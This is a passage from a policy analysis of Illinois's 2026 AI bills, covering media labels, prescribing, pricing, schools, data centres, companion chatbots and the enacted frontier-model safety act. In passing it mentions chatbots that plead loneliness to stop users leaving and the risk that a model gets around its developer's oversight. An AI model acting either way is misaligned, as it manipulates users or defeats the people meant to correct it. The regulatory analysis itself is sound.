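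| Websites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer models that fail to label content |

The attorney general could seek up to $5,000 per violation from the companies in the first three rows.

SB 3263 did not forbid users to remove labels. Suppose someone uses a well-known AI tool to make a fake video of a Chicago alderman taking a bribe. If they post the file directly on a large platform, viewers could check the label and learn that the video is fake. But if they play the video, film it with an old phone and post that instead, the new recording lacks the metadata, even though the platform removed nothing. A forger could also use a less popular tool, or a model downloaded before the law took effect.

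A missing label would therefore prove very little. The rule for cameras could eventually help, because labels would be evidence that footage is genuine, but people would keep using old phones without the labels for years. The rule for platforms is the most valuable of the five, because it would preserve labels when people share content without meaning to deceive anyone. Careless sharing is a large part of how fakes spread, and the bill would have done more to address it than to stop determined forgers.

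Edly-Allen had introduced an earlier version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Provenance Data Requirements Act* (2025), which required labels only on content that AI had generated entirely. SB 3263 was unclear about edited content. The label had to name the AI that "created or altered" the item, but it was required only on content that the AI "created". If a tool removed one person from a real photograph, the tool's maker could argue that no label was necessary, though such an edit can mislead people as badly as an invented picture. SB 3263 had eight sponsors, all Democrats, and went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to LegiScan's *Comments* (2026).

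### Health care

Ventura's prescription bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2993* (2026), would have barred physicians from letting AI prescribe medication unless they kept "full control and responsibility" for the prescription. The state's licensing department could have fined violators up to $10,000, the same maximum as in the 2025 AI therapy law.

Ventura's office said the bill required oversight by a licensed pharmacist, but in the text, the ban applied to people licensed under the Medical Practice Act, which covers physicians and chiropractors. The ban would not have covered the nurse practitioners and physician assistants who prescribe under other statutes.

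Hospitals' record systems already use AI to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Harris said these warnings had prevented serious injuries, and that a standard as vague as "full control and responsibility" could discourage clinicians from using them. She asked the legislature to state that existing uses of AI were outside the ban.

The risk to drug warnings seems small, since a program that warns a doctor about a prescription hasn't prescribed anything. Harris's proposed fix is too broad because it would protect any existing automated prescribing. An exemption for warnings would be enough. But Harris was right that the standard is vague. If a program renews prescriptions for blood pressure pills and a physician approves 200 of them with one click, she is legally responsible for all 200, but it is doubtful that she is in full control of them. The bill gave the licensing department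 the power to write rules, which could have dealt with such cases.

Harris had a stronger case against Stadelman's SB 3601, which would have required all licensed professionals to disclose every use of AI in an interaction with a client, at the start of a conversation or before writing. Harris gave the example of a doctor who, before entering a new prescription during a visit, would have to explain that the record system uses AI to check for drug interactions. Patients who hear this at every appointment will soon stop listening and may then miss a disclosure that matters, such as that AI wrote their diagnosis.

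Harris was less persuasive on Guzmán's SB 3702, about registered nurses. The bill required a patient's consent before a nurse used AI to transcribe a visit, and Harris thought notice would be enough. But recording someone describing their symptoms is much more intrusive than a drug warning, and asking permission takes a few seconds. The bill also prohibited AI in direct patient care. Harris asked senators to look at this more closely, because AI that can't do such work today may be able to soon.

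Harris recommended that AI laws share common definitions and that legislators review them regularly. SB 2993, SB 3180 and SB 3263 partly followed the first suggestion by borrowing the definition of AI in the Illinois Human Rights Act. None had a schedule for review.

### Prices, rents and jobs

Sen. Robert Peters's SB 2255, the Surveillance-Based Price Discrimination Act, dealt with sellers who use personal data to set prices. For example, an online store could charge a customer more for a wrench if it knows they have just searched for an emergency plumber. Peters said the bill would protect people from price gouging and threats to their privacy during an "affordability crisis", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Discounts can also depend on personal data, so a badly worded ban could stop a shop from sending coupons to its regular customers. The House's HB 5756 relied on disclosure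 and a right to opt out, so it carried less of this risk but left customers to protect themselves.

The two bills on rents, SB 1996 and SB 3678, addressed coordination between landlords. Landlords who agree with each other on rents break antitrust law. Software can have much the same effect if competing landlords give one company their private data on rents and vacancies, and its program recommends a rent to each of them. Tenants would then find similar rents wherever they looked, even though the landlords had never spoken to one another. Simmons's SB 3027 would have gone further in another market by banning AI from health care pricing.

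Simmons's SB 3571, one of two bills on work, would have added AI layoffs to the state's WARN Act, which requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs. In practice, it would be hard to decide when AI is the cause. A company that buys new software, reorganizes a department and loses a big client in the same year can attribute the layoffs to any of the three. Layoff notices also don't cover jobs that a company stops filling.

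Ventura's SB 3364 would have expanded the duty to notify people when AI is used in decisions about them, such as housing and employment decisions. The state still had no rules for the similar notices that employers must give, so the bill could have left landlords as confused as employers.

Business groups emphasized AI's usefulness at work. Andrew Cunningham of the Chamber of Commerce told Schweikert that many small businesses rely on AI to compete on limited budgets. Emily Dickens of the Society for Human Resource Management, who met lawmakers in March, wanted employers to balance innovation against the risk of excluding talented people from work. Neither comment is an argument against telling applicants that a program will screen them.

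No bill on the agenda was specifically about insurance. SB 3890 came closest, because it listed insurance decisions among those with significant effects on consumers.

### Schools and children online

The three school bills were modest. Ellman's SB 3358 and Preston's SB 3492 would have amended the School Code on technology guidance, and Sen. Robert Martwick's SB 3735 dealt with rights over technology and biometric information in education. Guidance helps teachers decide whether pupils may use a chatbot for an essay, but it does not by itself bind the companies that supply the software. SB 3890 would have affected those companies more directly, and it would have prevailed where it conflicted with Illinois's existing Student Online Personal Protection Act.

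The legislature's biggest decision on school technology that spring was to pass SB 2427, which requires every district to restrict pupils' use of cell phones during the school day. The bill was not on the subcommittee's agenda. Government Strategies' *2026 End-Of-Session Recap* (2026) describes the restriction as a priority Pritzker had pursued since 2025.

The seven bills on social media and age checks were mostly about children outside school. Ventura's SB 3264 would have required platforms to adopt policies against cyberbullying and set up online safety centers. Several others depended on knowing a user's age, including Harriss's SB 3945 on adult content and Rezin's SB 4046 on access to social media. Before the hearing, the computer industry's association raised the privacy concern that people may have to show identity documents repeatedly if every website checks ages for itself.

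Both chambers passed HB 5511, a House bill on age assurance that requires makers of devices and operating systems to help identify minors. Government Strategies reported that platforms would receive a signal giving the user's age category and would have to apply safer default settings for minors. A signal that reports only that a user is under 13 reveals far less than a passport scan. But if a child borrows a parent's tablet, every app on it may treat the child as an adult.

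### State agencies

None of the 47 bills appears to have set general rules for state agencies' own use of AI. Such rules typically require agencies to inventory their AI systems, assess the risks before adopting a new one, or have a person review important decisions. Schweikert reported that committees in both chambers had heard bills with recommendations on AI in state government, but no title on the subcommittee's list mentions the subject. The closest bill was Simmons's SB 2927, which would have had the state's commerce department study the impact of AI but would not have restricted any agency's use of it.

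The main privacy bills did little to fill the gap. SB 3890 exempted the state and local governments. SB 3180 applied to any "person or entity", so it may have covered an agency that offered the public a chatbot, but users could claim its fixed damages only from private entities. The agenda dealt more with the police. SB 3278 would have limited their access to household footage, and Guzmán's SB 1858 concerned the privacy of criminal justice data.

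This was a serious omission because people can't apply to a different state unemployment office, whereas they can often switch companies. If a program at that office wrongly marked a claim as fraudulent, SB 3890 would have given the claimant no right to see the data or question the result. A large private company that profiled the same person would have had to grant both rights.

### Data centers

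AI models run in data centers, buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. More than 100 new data center projects had moved forward across Illinois in recent years, according to The Center Square's *Lawmakers hear debate over data centers including revenue, headaches* (2026).

The most ambitious data center bill was Sen. Ram Villivalam's SB 4016, the POWER Act, which covered "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB4016* (2026), the bill would have required public notice, an assessment of a project's cumulative environmental impact, and an agreement on benefits for the surrounding community. It would also have prohibited nondisclosure agreements. When local officials sign such agreements with a developer, residents may not learn about a project until after the important decisions have been made.

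SB 4016 would have charged the data centers an annual fee based on their peak demand, the most power they draw at any one time. A grid has to be big enough for its busiest hours, so a data center that sometimes draws 200 megawatts needs twice as much capacity as one that draws a steady 100, even if both use the same amount of electricity in a year. The fees would have gone into two funds, one for public benefits and affordability and one to help community groups take part in official proceedings.

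Ventura's SB 3830 overlapped with this. It would have required data centers and AI operators to secure long-term plans for water and carbon-free energy, report what they used, reduce harm to their neighbors, and follow standards for closing sites and disposing of old equipment. Stadelman's SB 2181 was a narrower bill on reporting. Reporting doesn't itself save water or power, but a town needs it to tell whether a data center is using more than its owner promised.

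The House Executive Committee's hearings provide the best record of the arguments. Cohen Barnes, the mayor of DeKalb, testified on April 8 that a Meta data center, which opened there in 2023, had allowed significant tax relief for residents.

Eric Whitfield of the utility Ameren Illinois said on April 15 that new demand anywhere in MISO, the regional power market Ameren belongs to, affects Ameren's customers because capacity costs are regional. He gave Indiana and Wisconsin as examples, according to Capitol City Now's *IL House panel learns about data centers and the energy they use* (2026). The hearing's central theme was the unprecedented growth in Illinois's electricity demand, according to ISACo's *Illinois Lawmakers Examine Data Center Energy Demand in House Executive Committee Hearing* (2026).

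Barnes and Whitfield could both be right. DeKalb gets the tax revenue from its data center, while households across the region share the cost of the extra capacity. A town deciding whether to approve a project has little reason to count costs that mostly fall on other people, which is a good argument for state rules. Whitfield's point also shows the limits of those rules. Even if Illinois made its own data centers pay for the power plants they need, a data center in Indiana could still raise Illinois residents' bills.

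The April 22 hearing covered data centers' water use. ISACo's *Lawmakers Examine Data Center Water Use, Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that witnesses emphasized the link between water and energy, and warned that a data center may appear to use little or no water on site. Power plants often need water for cooling, so a data center that saves water by using more electricity may only move the water use elsewhere. A reporting rule that counted only on-site water would omit the water used to generate the data center's electricity.

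At a later House hearing, a witness argued that large data centers should be required to support renewable generation, to reduce pollution and pressure on the grid. Committee members asked who should bear the costs, how much say local communities should have over sites, and whether the state should slow down, according to ISACo's *House Committee Examines Data Center Growth, Grid Reliability, and Water Usage Concerns*. The committee took no action.

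The POWER Act did not advance in the spring, and legislators planned a summer of negotiations and listening sessions, according to WGLT's *Lawmakers, stakeholders are ready for summer of data center negotiations* (2026). Pritzker's proposal to pause tax incentives for data centers also failed. In September, according to Miller's *Coverage roundup* (2026), he said he wanted data centers to pay for their energy, preferably clean energy, and to install closed-loop water systems, which reuse the same water. That month, Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson and several city council members proposed a 12-month halt to new data centers in the city.

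The talks then broke down during the veto session. *Data center inaction* (Dougherty, 2026) reported on December 2 that environmental groups were calling for a moratorium if the legislature would not pass a comprehensive bill. Villivalam was also sponsoring a smaller bill that environmental advocates called "skinny". The last chance to pass the POWER Act is the lame duck session in January, according to *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026). A new General Assembly takes office on January 13, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

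## From the hearings to an eight-bill package, and what happened to it

Senate Democrats presented eight bills on AI on May 13, 2026, a little over a month after the hearings. The Senate passed all of them on May 21, but only two became law with their subject unchanged: SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and SB 318, which bans ticket-buying bots.

### How 47 bills became eight

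None of the eight bill numbers was on the April agenda. The senators put their texts into shell bills, which have low numbers because they were filed early in the two-year term. Ellman's chatbot bill, for instance, was SB 3384 in April and SB 316 in May. The Illinois General Assembly's first *Amendment to Senate Bill 316* replaced "everything after the enacting clause", the formula that opens every Illinois statute, so only the number was left from the original shell.

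A Senate committee approved all eight bills on the day of the news conference, and the full Senate voted eight days later. People outside the Capitol had little time to read the bills, especially since some were still changing. Ventura, for example, rewrote SB 317 two days before the vote.

Schweikert reported that Cunningham, who led the effort, called the package partly a product of the April hearings. Pluribus News' *Illinois Dems race to set AI guardrails before clock runs out* described it as a "more targeted approach" than the nearly 50 bills of April. "Partly" seems right, because seven of the eight bills resemble an April bill by the same sponsor, and those April bills existed before anyone testified. The hearings could still have influenced which ones the Democrats chose and how they rewrote them.

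| May bill | Sponsor | Subject | Closest April bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Edly-Allen | Frontier models | SB 3312 |
| SB 316 | Ellman | Companion chatbots | SB 3384 |
| SB 317 | Ventura | Customer service chatbots | SB 2995 |
| SB 318 | Stadelman | Ticket bots | SB 3602 |
| SB 340 | Murphy | Consumer data privacy | SB 2875 |
| SB 343 | Guzmán | Rent-setting software | SB 1996 |
| SB 415 | Villa | Biometric systems in schools | Part of SB 3735 |
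| SB 416 | Martwick | AI in grading | SB 3735 |

These matches rest on the bills' titles, subjects and sponsors, because the Democrats published no account of how they chose the bills. The least certain match is SB 415. Its sponsor, Sen. Karina Villa, had no bill on the April agenda and said she acted because students in her district worried about schools capturing their biometric data. But Martwick's SB 3735 had dealt with both technology and biometric information in schools, so the senators may have split that bill in two.

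The eight bills were probably not chosen on merit alone. Each had a different sponsor, all Democrats. Ventura went from nine bills to one, and Edly-Allen and Stadelman went from five to one each. Rezin, a Republican who had brought five bills in April, had none in the package, though her views on chatbots were close to those of the Democratic sponsors. A caucus sharing credit among its members would be more likely to produce this list than a committee ranking 47 bills by quality.

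Having a model in another state also helped. Cunningham said the senators had followed legislation in California and New York, and Murphy based SB 340 on a Minnesota law. A bill modeled on an existing law takes less time to draft, and companies can't easily complain that it adds to a patchwork of state laws.

### What the Democrats left out

The package left out the two most disputed liability proposals from the April hearings: Cunningham's shield for frontier developers and Ventura's plan to define AI as a product. It also left out Rezin's ban on disclaimers for bad chatbot advice.

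Dropping both the shield and the product definition left the two sides in different positions. Injured people kept all their existing claims under tort law, while developers did not gain the new protection they would have had under the shield. Plaintiffs did lose the chance of a clear answer on whether a chatbot is a product, so they still have to win that argument in court.

The personal data category shrank the most, from ten bills in April to one in the package. The package left out Ventura's limits on training AI with users' conversations, Edly-Allen's labels for AI-generated media, the rules on AI that prescribes medication, and the notices of layoffs due to AI. The data center bills went into separate negotiations.

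The package's most puzzling omission is the ban in Edly-Allen's SB 3262 on chatbots pleading loneliness or distress when a user tries to leave. Complying would have cost honest companies almost nothing, and no witness is known to have defended the practice. Legilist's *SB 3262* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee, with its last action on May 22, the day after the Senate passed the package.

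### SB 316: companion chatbots

Most of Ellman's bill changed, but it kept its title, its crisis protocol and its reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a person.

| | SB 3384 (April) | SB 316 (as the Senate passed it) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Detect signs of it and refer the user to a crisis service | Also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it |
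| Public reporting | None | Describe the protocol online and publish the yearly number of users referred to crisis services |
| Claiming to be human | No rule | Take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Minors | No special rules | Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and encouragement of such conduct |
| Who could sue | Attorney general | Attorney general, county prosecutors and anyone who suffers actual damage |
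| Penalties for the state to seek | Up to $15,000 a day | Those in the state's Consumer Fraud Act |
| Where the penalties go | All to the state's fund for the 988 crisis line | A quarter to the 988 fund until 2032, then half; the rest to the attorney general's fund or the county |

Some of the additions, such as the annual count and the rule against claiming to be human, resemble parts of SB 3262. But SB 316 did not require outside audits, so the public would have had to trust the companies' figures.

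The first amendment defined a companion as any AI system with human-like responses that was "capable of meeting a user's social needs". That would have included ChatGPT, which many people use for company. The version that passed returned to SB 3384's narrower test, which excludes software that never asks unprompted questions about emotions.

SB 3384's exemption for efficiency and research tools could have exempted general assistants too. The final Senate text of SB 316 fixed this by limiting the exemption to bots marketed to businesses. But a company selling an assistant to the public could still have argued that the bill didn't cover it because it never asks unprompted emotional questions, so a teenager who confided in a homework assistant might have had no protection.

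SB 316 also introduced a new problem by changing the definition of a companion. SB 3384 had defined it as a "system", but SB 316 called it a "product", which it defined as "any tangible object or goods distributed in commerce", along with connected services. A chatbot on a website is not tangible. Character.AI had already made that argument against strict liability in the Florida case, and a company could have used it to claim that SB 316 did not cover chatbots. A court would probably have rejected this reading, since it would leave the act with almost nothing to regulate, but the House could have removed the risk by restoring the word "system".

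Another amendment exempted chatbots from the 2025 law on AI therapy if they followed SB 316 and did not provide therapy. Without the exemption, a company might have worried that responding to a suicidal user, as SB 316 required, would count as unlicensed therapy.

Industry opposition became more detailed once the bill reached the House. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 316, the Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*, argued on behalf of the trade association NetChoice that the bill would cover productivity apps and customer relationship software. This is unconvincing because the text exempted business tools. Bos's summary of the definition also left out the requirement that the software ask unprompted questions about emotions, which few productivity apps do.

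CCIA (2026) asked the House to limit the rules on minors to cases where a company actually knows a user is a minor. Under SB 316, a company's knowledge could come from any information or inference it had, including an age it had assigned to the user for advertising. Both trade associations warned that companies would respond by collecting more data to check ages, but the bill seems to give them a reason to collect less. A company that never asked for or estimated ages would know about fewer minors and so have fewer duties, unless it aimed its chatbot at children. The bill also said that no company had to collect data it did not otherwise collect.

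Bos most harshly criticized a clause preserving other legal remedies, including product liability suits, saying it would make developing AI in Illinois "economically impossible". But the clause created no new claims. Families can already bring those suits, and companies still offer chatbots in Illinois. Bos's better point was that a company could obey the whole act and still be sued. The legislature could have addressed this by letting courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which would have helped careful companies defend themselves without giving them immunity.

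The two associations also objected to the number of possible enforcers. Illinois has 102 counties, each with its own State's Attorney, and prosecutors in Chicago and Peoria might read a phrase such as "reasonable measures" differently. Businesses already face this risk under the Consumer Fraud Act, which county prosecutors can enforce against any business in the state.

### SB 317: customer service chatbots

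Ventura's bill would have required businesses to tell consumers at the start of a conversation that they were dealing with an automated system. The attorney general could have enforced this, and consumers could have sued for actual damages.

SB 317 also became narrower. The first version covered any AI that converses with a consumer in real time by text or voice. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 317* (2026), which Ventura filed on May 19, covered only customer service systems, complementing SB 316, which exempted them. Ventura's office had promoted the April version partly as a way to let people ask for a human, but accounts of SB 317 describe only the duty to disclose. Someone stuck with a bot that doesn't understand the question would benefit more from a right to reach a person than from the notice.

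A clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Consumer Artificial Intelligence Notice Act* would have made regulating these disclosures "an exclusive power and function of the State". This would have stopped Chicago and other home rule governments, which have broad powers of their own, from regulating them. A single statewide rule spares businesses from checking local ordinances. Technology companies make the same argument for a single national rule, which the bill's supporters were resisting.

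### SB 318, SB 340 and SB 343: tickets, data and rents

Stadelman's SB 318 forbids people to use bots, multiple accounts or multiple internet addresses to buy more tickets than a seller allows. It also bars them from bypassing online queues and presale codes. The version presented in May would have barred resellers from falsely claiming to represent an artist, team or venue, and required venues to disclose how many tickets they were holding back from a sale.

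A federal law has banned similar methods of getting around ticket limits since 2016, so SB 318 was a modest step. It also has the least to do with AI of any bill in the package, since a ticket bot can be a simple script that refreshes a page and fills in a form.

Murphy's SB 340 would have let consumers opt out of having their data used for targeted advertising or sold to third parties. It would have banned companies from selling the most sensitive data whether or not the consumer opted out. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Illinois End of Session Report* (2026), the bill would also have required companies to assess the privacy risks of their data processing, and left enforcement to the attorney general and State's Attorneys.

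Accounts differ on how Murphy's bill treated automated decisions about loans, jobs and insurance. Schweikert described a ban on selling personal data to influence these decisions, while McGuireWoods Consulting described a right to opt out of listed uses. An opt-out is more likely, since Murphy based the bill on a Minnesota law that gives consumers one. It would have protected people much less than a ban, because someone applying for a loan may not know they can opt out.

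Guzmán's SB 343 would have amended the state's antitrust law to stop landlords from coordinating rents through shared software. A representative of Illinois REALTORS, the real estate agents' association, testified that the bill placed liability on landlords as users of the software rather than on the software itself.

This objection has some merit, since a landlord with three apartments may not know where a program gets its figures and could face an antitrust claim for following its recommendations. But landlords supply the private data and decide whether to charge the recommended rent. If only the software company were liable, landlords could keep benefiting from coordinated rents at little risk. The bill could have met the objection and kept most of its effect by making landlords liable only if they knew, or should have known, that the program pooled competitors' data.

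### SB 415 and SB 416: schools

Villa's SB 415 would have restricted schools' use of biometric systems, including facial recognition on school cameras. The state's biometric privacy law applies to private companies, so it doesn't give pupils the same protection against public school districts. The version the Senate passed would have allowed schools to use such systems only for legitimate instructional purposes, but it let each district decide which purposes were legitimate.

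Republicans on the committee worried that the bill would make schools less safe. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he prioritized students' security over an individual visitor's privacy. Facial recognition could help a school spot someone it has banned, such as an expelled student or a violent parent, but it can't recognize an attacker whose face is not in its database. Curran acknowledged that the technology might not yet be precise, and a false match at a school entrance could put an innocent visitor in danger. The Republicans still voted for the bill in committee. Villa promised an amendment to clarify how the bill would treat existing contracts and whether it covered teachers and visitors as well as students.

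Martwick's SB 416 would have required school boards to bar teachers from using AI to grade work that calls for professional judgment. Machines could still have marked multiple-choice tests. Boards would also have had to approve any AI model that schools used and send schools a list of the approved models at the start of each year.

Martwick argued that AI grades reflect biases built into the systems. Teachers have biases too, so bias alone is not a complete case for a ban. A better reason is that students can ask a teacher to explain a grade, and a teacher who didn't read the essay would find that difficult. The ban would have been hard to enforce, though, because a principal has no simple way to find out that a teacher pasted essays into a chatbot at home.

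### The Senate votes

On May 21 the Senate passed SB 316, SB 318, SB 415 and SB 416 unanimously. SB 317 passed 56–1 and SB 340 passed 54–3. The rent bill, SB 343, passed by a narrower margin, 34–21.

SB 340 gained the most support in those eight days. Like SB 343, the rent bill, it had left committee on a party-line vote, but almost every Republican who voted on the floor supported it. SB 343 lost support. With 40 Democrats and 19 Republicans in the chamber, at least six Democrats did not vote for it, and at least two voted against it. This opposition within the majority party was a bad sign for the bill's chances in the House.

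Republicans otherwise welcomed the package. The Illinois Senate GOP's statement, *AI Transparency*, said that federal action would be ideal but that states "cannot afford to wait". The Democrats' release used nearly the same words about the federal government.

### What the House did

The House passed SB 318 unanimously on May 31 after amending it, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day. Pritzker signed it on June 25. Reed (2026) reported in *Illinois to see 4 new consumer protection laws enacted* that he signed four bills against deceptive and fraudulent business practices that day. SB 318 was presumably one of them.

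Guzmán had used a shell bill, SB 343, to get a rent measure through the Senate quickly. On May 28 a House member filed an amendment that replaced everything about rents with "quick take" powers for Cook County and Calumet City. Quick take lets a government acquire land before a court has settled the price. Both chambers passed this version, so SB 343 went to the governor as a bill about land for economic development.

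The other five bills, SB 316, SB 317, SB 340, SB 415 and SB 416, went to the House Executive Committee on May 21 and did not leave it. On May 13, Cunningham had said that the leaders of the two chambers had met that week to make a plan, and that he was confident both chambers would pass bills on the problems they wanted to solve. The House evidently considered most of the eight bills less urgent than the Senate did.

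The legislature did tax targeted advertising. Its revenue bill, SB 3019, imposes a 10% tax on targeted advertising services from January 2027 on companies with more than $1 million in receipts from them in Illinois. Large social media platforms will also pay a monthly fee based on the number of Illinois users whose data they collect. The advertising tax may not survive in court. Residents still lack the right to opt out of targeted advertising, which SB 340 would have given them.

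### Personalized pricing and children's online safety

Two House bills on subjects from the April agenda got further than the five. Hirschauer's HB 4248 would have banned surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices. It made exceptions for certain price changes and for judging creditworthiness, and only the attorney general could enforce it. It was stronger than Hirschauer's disclosure bill, HB 5756. Peters, whose SB 2255 had addressed the same subject in April, sponsored HB 4248 in the Senate.

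The House passed HB 4248 by 78–19 on May 22. The Senate amended it and passed it by 41–16 on May 31, but the House has not voted on whether to concur, the last step before the bill goes to the governor.

HB 5511, Gong-Gershowitz's bill on age assurance, fared better. Its default protections apply if a platform knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor. It also bars notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. and stops addictive social media platforms from autoplaying videos. Hytrek (2026), in *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children*, described the aim as making the platforms less addictive for minors.

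The House passed HB 5511 by 82–27 in April. On June 1 the Senate unanimously passed an amended version, and the House unanimously agreed to it later that day. The bill was still awaiting Pritzker's signature on June 29. It is probably law by now, even without his signature, because his deadline to act passed by the end of August and there seems to be no report of a veto. HB 5511 deals mainly with social media, so it is no substitute for the crisis protocol in SB 316.

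### Why the five bills stalled

House leaders do not appear to have given a public reason. Government Strategies, a lobbying firm, blamed the calendar, saying the two chambers were seldom in Springfield together and so had few chances to negotiate before a last-minute rush over the budget. The five bills reached the House only ten days before the scheduled end of the session.

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the House passed SB 315 and SB 318, which arrived on the same day as the others. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and SB 318 dealt with ticket bots, which hardly anyone will defend in public. But SB 316 had organized opponents. CCIA's letter arrived the day after the Senate vote, and Bos testified five days later.

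Opposition may also have stopped SB 340. Government Strategies attributed the failure of SB 93, a separate bill on health data, to "significant industry opposition", and SB 340 would have affected many more kinds of business. This explanation doesn't fit the two school bills, which passed the Senate unanimously and had no known industry campaign against them. They may not have been a priority for anyone in the final week.

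The House was also still working out its own position. Gong-Gershowitz, who led the House's AI working group, sponsored SB 316 and SB 317 in the House and wrote HB 5511. She got HB 5511 through on the final day. With so little time, she may have had to choose among the bills, and the House had already passed HB 5511 once.

### The veto session and the January deadline

The General Assembly returned on November 17–19 and December 1–3. The accounts of those six days report no vote on the five bills or on HB 4248, so all of them seem to be where they were in June.

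Other subjects occupied the legislators. With one day left, they were still adjusting a bill meant to keep the Chicago Bears in the state, according to CBS News' *Illinois state lawmakers still fine-tuning Chicago Bears stadium legislation*. Miller (2026) reported in *Isabel’s morning briefing* that they passed it on December 3, along with a plan for a hotel and convention center expansion in Springfield. They left without approving the $150 million that Chicago's public schools had hoped for.

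An earlier version of the stadium bill, with Cunningham as its Senate sponsor, had stalled in June because, as with HB 4248, the House took no concurrence vote. Legislative leaders cared enough about the stadium proposal to finish it in the veto session, but they evidently gave the AI bills lower priority.

The remaining opportunity is a lame duck session in early January. Under the Illinois constitution, a bill passed after May 31 needs a three-fifths vote in each chamber to take effect before the following June, but from January 1 a simple majority is enough again. HB 4248 needs only the House's concurrence. The other five need approval from the House Executive Committee and the full House, and if the House changes any of them, the Senate must vote on it again.

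Every bill that has not passed both chambers dies when the 105th General Assembly takes office on January 13, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same texts, but the bills will get new numbers and start again from the first reading, and the Senate's May 21 votes will no longer count. Edly-Allen said in May that the package was "not one and done".

None of the 47 April bills is known to have passed the Senate under its own number. After the hearings, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3384* (2026) still listed February 18 as the date of the last action. Seven of the 47 had close successors in the May package, and two of those successors, SB 315 and SB 318, became law.

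| Bill | Subject | Senate | House | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Frontier models | Passed 52–5 | Passed unanimously | Law |
| SB 316 | Companion chatbots | Passed unanimously | In committee since May 21 | Pending until January 13 |
| SB 317 | Customer service chatbots | Passed 56–1 | In committee since May 21 | Pending until January 13 |
| SB 318 | Ticket bots | Passed unanimously | Passed unanimously | Law |
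| SB 340 | Consumer data privacy | Passed 54–3 | In committee since May 21 | Pending until January 13 |
| SB 343 | Rent-setting software | Passed 34–21 | Substituted a land measure | Rent provisions dropped |
| SB 415 | Biometric systems in schools | Passed unanimously | In committee since May 21 | Pending until January 13 |
| SB 416 | AI in grading | Passed unanimously | In committee since May 21 | Pending until January 13 |
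| HB 4248 | Surveillance pricing | Passed 41–16 with changes | Passed 78–19; no concurrence vote | Pending until January 13 |
| HB 5511 | Children's online safety | Passed unanimously with changes | Passed 82–27; concurred unanimously | Probably law |
| The 47 April bills | Various | None known to have passed | None known to have arrived | Seven have successors in the package, two of them now law |

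## The law that came out of it: the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

SB 315 became Public Act 104-0538, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It grew out of Edly-Allen's SB 3312 and kept that bill's title, its definition of catastrophic risk and its requirement for a safety framework. In May the senators added annual outside audits, faster incident reporting, whistleblower protection and higher penalties for repeat violations.

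### Who and what the act covers

The enacted text uses the thresholds from the April bills. A frontier developer is one that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory that a big technology company controls counts as large.

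Only the legislature can change these numbers. The state's emergency management agency can recommend updates in an annual report, but the first report isn't due until January 1, 2029.

The act sets the threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 billion, as SB 3312 did. News reports disagree on the figure, and Dougherty gave it as $1 million. That threshold would have made the law much broader, because an ordinary ransomware attack on one company can cost more than $1 million.

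At the signing, Didech, the House sponsor, argued that the harms were not theoretical. He said there had already been an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a municipal water utility in which the attackers used AI. Neither example fits the act well. A chatbot that advises a gunman is not helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and it is not acting alone or escaping anyone's control. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The act makes developers plan for much larger and rarer events than the ones Didech cited.

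### The framework and the transparency report

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, such as its use of outside testers and the security of its unreleased model weights. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

The act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. It requires a company to describe how it "approaches" them, and Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) shows that California uses the same word. A framework explaining that the company seldom uses outside testers would apparently satisfy the requirement. New York's wording is a little stricter because companies must describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the California and New York frameworks identical.

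A frontier developer of any size must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report includes the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put this information in the model card it already publishes.

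### Models that companies use internally

The act requires a company to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so a company that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't have to publish one. Companies don't release every model they build. Anthropic, for example, said that its Mythos model was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

The act relies mostly on confidential reports to oversee how large developers use their own models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the emergency management agency a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's freedom of information law. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send, but from 2028 its framework must explain how it assesses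 and manages this risk, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

### The annual audit

Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first count as large, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal use, misleading statements and redactions. The report must also explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

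The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, whereas SB 3261 would have let companies keep the report private. But the act gives the attorney general and the agency a right to see only the redacted copy, so they may find it hard to tell whether a company has blacked out too much.

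The audit does not directly cover incident reports or the treatment of whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections of the act. The act sets a date for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit, so the first audits may not become public until 2029.

### Incident reports

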